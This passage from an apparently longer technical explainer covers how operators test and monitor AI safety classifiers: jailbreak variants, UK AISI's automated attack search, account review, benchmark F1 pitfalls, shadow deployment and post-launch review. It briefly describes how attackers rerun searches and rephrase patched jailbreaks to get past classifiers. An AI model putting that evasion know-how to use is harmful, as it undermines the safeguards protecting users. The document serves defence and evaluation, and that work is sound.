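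Retraining on the exact text of an attack probably achieves little. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them because developers tend to patch widely shared prompts, but the underlying technique often still works in a new form. A developer should therefore generate many variants of each successful attack, keep some of them out of training, and test the new classifier on those. The developer then has to set the threshold again. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop its automated search, because it can rerun the search on the new version.

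### Limiting attempts and reviewing accounts

An attacker who needs hundreds of thousands of attempts can be caught by a pattern that isn't visible in any single exchange. UK AISI ran its search on accounts exempt from bans and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

A rate limit slows the search. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would take almost two years to make 660,000 queries. Someone with 100 accounts would need about a week, so the operator also has to look for accounts that behave alike.

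Account review works because repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a user who receives 1,000 harmless answers can expect one flag, and if false alarms are independent, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts and is flagged on 10% of them would have 100 flags. But false alarms aren't independent. If the classifier flags 2% of the answers to a toxicologist's ordinary questions, the toxicologist would have about 20 flags after 1,000 answers, so a person should read the flagged exchanges before the operator suspends anyone.

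The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. UK AISI's query counts show that such an attack would be conspicuous, but its researchers did not run the search from accounts that could be banned. Anthropic says it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger its classifiers in real use, and update the classifiers if it found a weakness, but it did neither during the 2025 demonstration. An operator could test both by letting a red team attack the live system from ordinary accounts and recording how many attempts each attacker makes before the operator notices.

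## Testing on benchmarks and on real traffic

An operator choosing a guard model usually starts with published benchmark scores. Lenin and colleagues give one of the wider comparisons for harmful answers, covering HaloGuard 2.0 and 17 models from other developers. Here are five of its rows. The last column shows the average recalculated from four of the six benchmarks.

| Guard model | Who ran the test | Average F1, six benchmarks | Without HarmBench and SafeRLHF |
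|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | its developers | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | its developers | 83.6% | 85.9% |
| Shieldstral | its developers | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | Shieldstral's developers | 80.9% | 83.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard's developers | 68.9% | 71.9% |

Lenin and colleagues tested only their own model. They copied the other scores from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and from Calvi and colleagues' paper on Shieldstral, so the top three scores all come from developers testing their own product. HaloGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points but falls slightly behind when its thresholds are set using different answers from those in the test.

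HaloGuard has the best score on only two of the six benchmarks, HarmBench and SafeRLHF. Its developers used 400 answers from HarmBench and 5,978 from SafeRLHF. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the guard model of that name, used 602 and 2,000, and Qwen's team generally followed its settings. HaloGuard therefore leads only on the two benchmarks where its test answers differed most from those used for the other models, and without them it drops from first place to fourth. Fourth is still respectable for a model with 0.8 billion parameters that classifies an answer before processing all of it. Only a test of all five models on the same answers would show whether its two leads are genuine.

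### The score for flagging everything

F1 depends heavily on the base rate π, the share of answers in the test set that are harmful. A classifier that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This value is the baseline for judging any published F1 score.

| Benchmark | Share harmful | Flag everything | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
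| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 72.9% | 68.6% | 86.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 50.0% | 66.7% | 42.5% | 70.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 65.3% | 63.7% | 86.1% |
| HarmBench | 45.3% | 62.4% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 29.8% | 88.9% | 92.1% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 29.0% | 66.4% | 78.9% |

Llama Guard 4 has similarly mediocre F1 scores on WildGuardTest (66.4%) and BeaverTails (68.6%). Its WildGuardTest score is more than twice what flagging every answer would achieve. On BeaverTails, its flags aren't random, but it misses so many harmful answers that it scores lower than flagging everything. *WildGuard* reports that even GPT-4 scored only 67.9% on SafeRLHF, about one point above flagging everything.

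Qwen3Guard's scores also depend on whether it runs in strict or loose mode. The model can label a text "controversial", which strict mode counts as harmful and loose mode counts as safe. Strict mode does better on SafeRLHF (70.5% against 64.2%), and loose mode does better on XSTest-Response (93.7% against 92.1%). The headline average in Qwen's report, 83.9% over seven English sets of answers, uses the better mode's score for each set. An operator can't choose the mode by benchmark on live traffic, and could instead hope for the 83.6% average that strict mode gives across all seven sets. Lenin and colleagues used strict mode for every benchmark.

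### Two versions of SafeRLHF

Lek and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 87.6% on SafeRLHF, more than double the figure above. For most of the other models that both teams report, the two teams' results also differ widely on SafeRLHF and agree closely elsewhere. ShieldGemma 27B is an exception, scoring far lower in Lek and colleagues' tests on all three sets of answers used in both comparisons.

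| Guard model | SafeRLHF: Qwen's report | SafeRLHF: Lek and colleagues | BeaverTails: Qwen's report | BeaverTails: Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.5% | 87.6% | 68.6% | 69.8% |
| NemoGuard | 57.6% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| WildGuard | 64.2% | 92.4% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 70.5% | 89.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The close agreement on BeaverTails makes it unlikely that one team ran these four models wrongly or used a different threshold. How the teams say they chose their data doesn't explain the gap either. *WildGuard* kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe answer, and sampled 1,000 of these prompts with both answers. Lek and colleagues say they followed this rule, sampled 1,000 prompt-answer pairs and reduced every label to safe or unsafe.

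The answers themselves or their labels must have differed between the two sets, because a different share of harmful answers can't explain the gap in F1. To reach an F1 of 87.6%, Llama Guard 4 must have caught at least 78% of the harmful answers, even if it raised no false alarms. If it also caught 78% in a balanced set and flagged every harmless answer there, its F1 would still be 56%, well above 42.5%. Finding out whether the answers or the labels differed would take an item-by-item comparison of the two sets.

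*RealGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard model, lists 70.9% for Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B on SafeRLHF, close to Qwen's own figure. The version with lower scores therefore seems to be more common, though its labels aren't necessarily better.

This mismatch can affect how models rank. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports 95.4% on SafeRLHF for its own model, in a table where no other model exceeds 70.5%. The other models' scores match Qwen's to the decimal, so the developers probably copied them. A score of 95.4% would not stand out much on Lek and colleagues' version, where LLaDA-Guard reached 93.0%. *OpenGuardrails* reports an average lead of eight points over the next best model across four benchmarks, but the lead falls to about two points without SafeRLHF. SafeRLHF scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers demonstrably used the same items.

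### Training data related to the test

A model can also score well because its training data resembles the test. BeaverDam, which was trained on BeaverTails, had the best score of any model in *WildGuard*'s comparison on the BeaverTails test set (89.9%) and on SafeRLHF, which shares its prompts with BeaverTails. On HarmBench it scored only 58.4%, compared with 86.3% for WildGuard.

Training data and benchmarks are often connected less directly. WildGuard's training data includes human-written prompts from Anthropic's public collections, and some BeaverTails prompts come from one of the same collections. Training WildGuard without the human-written prompts lowered its F1 on BeaverTails from 84.4% to 79.6%. Its score on XSTest-Response, whose prompts come from elsewhere, fell much further, from 94.7% to 81.8%, so the model evidently also learned something more general from the human-written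 prompts.

Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, so they took the simplest precaution and left both out of their main comparison. Lenin and colleagues kept training and testing less separate, because they used errors on the six benchmarks to help decide what their corrective training data should contain.

### A comparison that tested only prompts

Artificial Analysis published its 2026 comparison of guard models in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own models are among those compared. It ran the models on 7,232 prompts and left the answer field empty. An operator can learn little from the ranking about output classifiers, because a model that classifies prompts well doesn't always classify answers well. In Lenin and colleagues' compilation, PolyGuard-Qwen averages 87.0% on prompts, slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B at 86.2%, but on answers it averages 72.9%,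 almost 11 points behind.

The average score also depends on how the datasets are weighted. Artificial Analysis gave its three datasets equal weight, so each of the 450 XSTest prompts counts about 11 times as much as each of the 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. Artificial Analysis also wrote the policy for models that take one as input. It gave ShieldGemma, for example, a guideline broader than the model's four advertised categories, so a poor score could be due to the guideline's wording as much as to the model.

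ToxicChat is closer to real use, since only about 7% of its prompts are toxic. Sets of answers usually have a much larger share of harmful items. On the 12,347 answers in its six benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 had a precision of 84.1%, a recall of 80.5% and a false alarm rate of 14.3%. If those error rates held on a million live answers, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier would raise 805 correct flags and about 143,000 false ones, a precision of 0.6%. Precision on real traffic should be much higher, because benchmark developers choose harmless answers that are hard to judge and most chat is easy to judge, but a benchmark can't be used to measure how much higher.

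### Scoring live traffic without acting on it

In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live answers and the system records the scores, but users receive their answers as usual. The operator can then count how many answers the classifier would have stopped at any threshold, and run two classifiers on the same traffic to compare them. Reviewers can also read the rest of an answer past the point where the classifier would have cut it off.

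A shadow deployment doesn't show how people would react to the new classifier. A user whose answer disappears may rephrase the question and trigger the classifier again, or may leave. Attackers also can't probe the classifier, because its decisions have no visible effect. If an older classifier is still protecting users, as it should be for dangerous subjects, it cuts off some of the harmful answers needed to test the new one.

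Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compare with 0.38% for the first system, in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The comparison probably overstates the progress. The earlier figure is a 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error, the true rise could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The older system also guarded a different model under a different constitution.

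In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues make a closer comparison, with their own version of the older design. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system refused 0.05%, about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused less than either, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the new system needed the least compute of the four and had the lowest rate of serious failures in red-teaming.

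None of these is the flag rate of an output classifier alone. The older design had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and either could cause a refusal. An exchange classifier judges the prompt before any answer exists, then keeps judging the answer together with the prompt.

### Equal flag rates, different classifiers

You can't tell from a flag rate how many flags were wrong or how many harmful answers the classifier missed. The two rows below are invented examples, each with a million answers and a flag rate of 0.05%.

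| | Harmful answers | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100 | 90 | 410 | 10 | 18% | 90% |
| Classifier B | 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 550 | 90% | 45% |

A low flag rate is also partly a choice. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to flag about 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so it is unsurprising that they flagged a small share of production traffic. The achievement is stopping attacks while flagging so few conversations, and the evidence for it comes from red-teaming.

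### False alarms in public: Claude Fable 5

Many users got false alarms when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company blocked almost all biology questions at first, so a student with a harmless question about cells could get an answer from a weaker model. The retraining described earlier cut these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

Suppose 1,000 test requests fell back at launch and 150 did after the change. If the new classifier still caught every harmful request that the old one had, at most 150 of the original 1,000 were harmful, so the precision at launch was at most 15%. But the new classifier may instead have missed harmful requests among the 850 it released. The drop in fallbacks is consistent with both explanations, so after a change of this kind, an operator should first review a sample of the released requests under the new rules to find out which is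 correct.

A useful side effect of the notice was that users could see when a classifier had acted and complain. Misses produce no such complaints, because someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. An operator who relies on user feedback will therefore tend to adjust thresholds to block less, letting more harm through over time. Anthropic did not do this everywhere, and it used a wider safety margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1.

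### Monitoring after launch

To estimate both kinds of error, people have to read answers on both sides of the threshold. Here is an invented example of one week's review for an assistant that wrote a million answers.

| Answers | Number | Reviewed | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 | 150 |
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
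| All others | 994,500 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to about 3,000 |

The precision of about 30% is fairly well established, but recall is much less certain. If the last group contains no harmful answers, the classifier caught 150 of 250, or 60%. If that group contains 3,000, which a sample of 1,000 with no harmful answers can't rule out, recall is below 5%. Reading another thousand random answers would barely help. Reviewers would learn more by having a second classifier of a different design rank the last group, then reading the answers it ranks highest. The number of harmful answers they find is a minimum count of the first classifier's misses, because this method won't find those that both classifiers overlook.

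The flag rate is still useful as an alarm. With 500 flags expected in a week, chance moves the count by about 22, so 600 flags suggest that something has changed. The cause could be an attack, a news event or a software fault. It could also be one persistent user, so the operator should count flagged accounts as well as flagged answers.

Averages over all traffic can hide a failure in one language. On a benchmark of translated answers, Qwen's team measured an F1 of 74.5% for WildGuard in English and 44.4% in Arabic. If 2% of an assistant's traffic is in Arabic, that gap will barely change the overall score. Topics need a separate check because a low score on one topic may need a different fix. Llama Guard 4 scored 66.8% on BeaverTails answers translated into Chinese but 22.9% on Qwen's Chinese test of politically sensitive answers. The model can evidently classify much of the Chinese text,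 so the second score probably reflects a difference in policy. More Chinese training data would not fix that unless the operator first decided whether such answers count as harmful.

A classifier can also perform worse when the model it checks changes, even if the classifier itself stays the same. Qwen's team had reasoning models respond to prompts from the BeaverTails test set and had people label the resulting reasoning and answers. WildGuard's F1 fell from 84.4% on the original BeaverTails answers to 71.4% on these texts, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 68.6% to 59.3%. Qwen3Guard, whose training data included reasoning, lost less than three points. Some of the drop may come from a different share of harmful texts, but an operator who switches to a reasoning model and shows its reasoning to users should expect this kind of decline.

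Before replacing the language model, the operator should run a fixed set of prompts through the new one and have people label its answers. A linear probe needs refitting even if the new model writes almost the same text. With any classifier, the operator then refits the probability correction, sets the threshold again and runs the updated classifier in shadow mode. The old labelled answers remain useful for detecting software faults, because an unchanged classifier should still give them the same scores. Changing one thing at a time also helps, since an operator who replaces the classifier and the language model on the same day won't know which caused a jump in flags.
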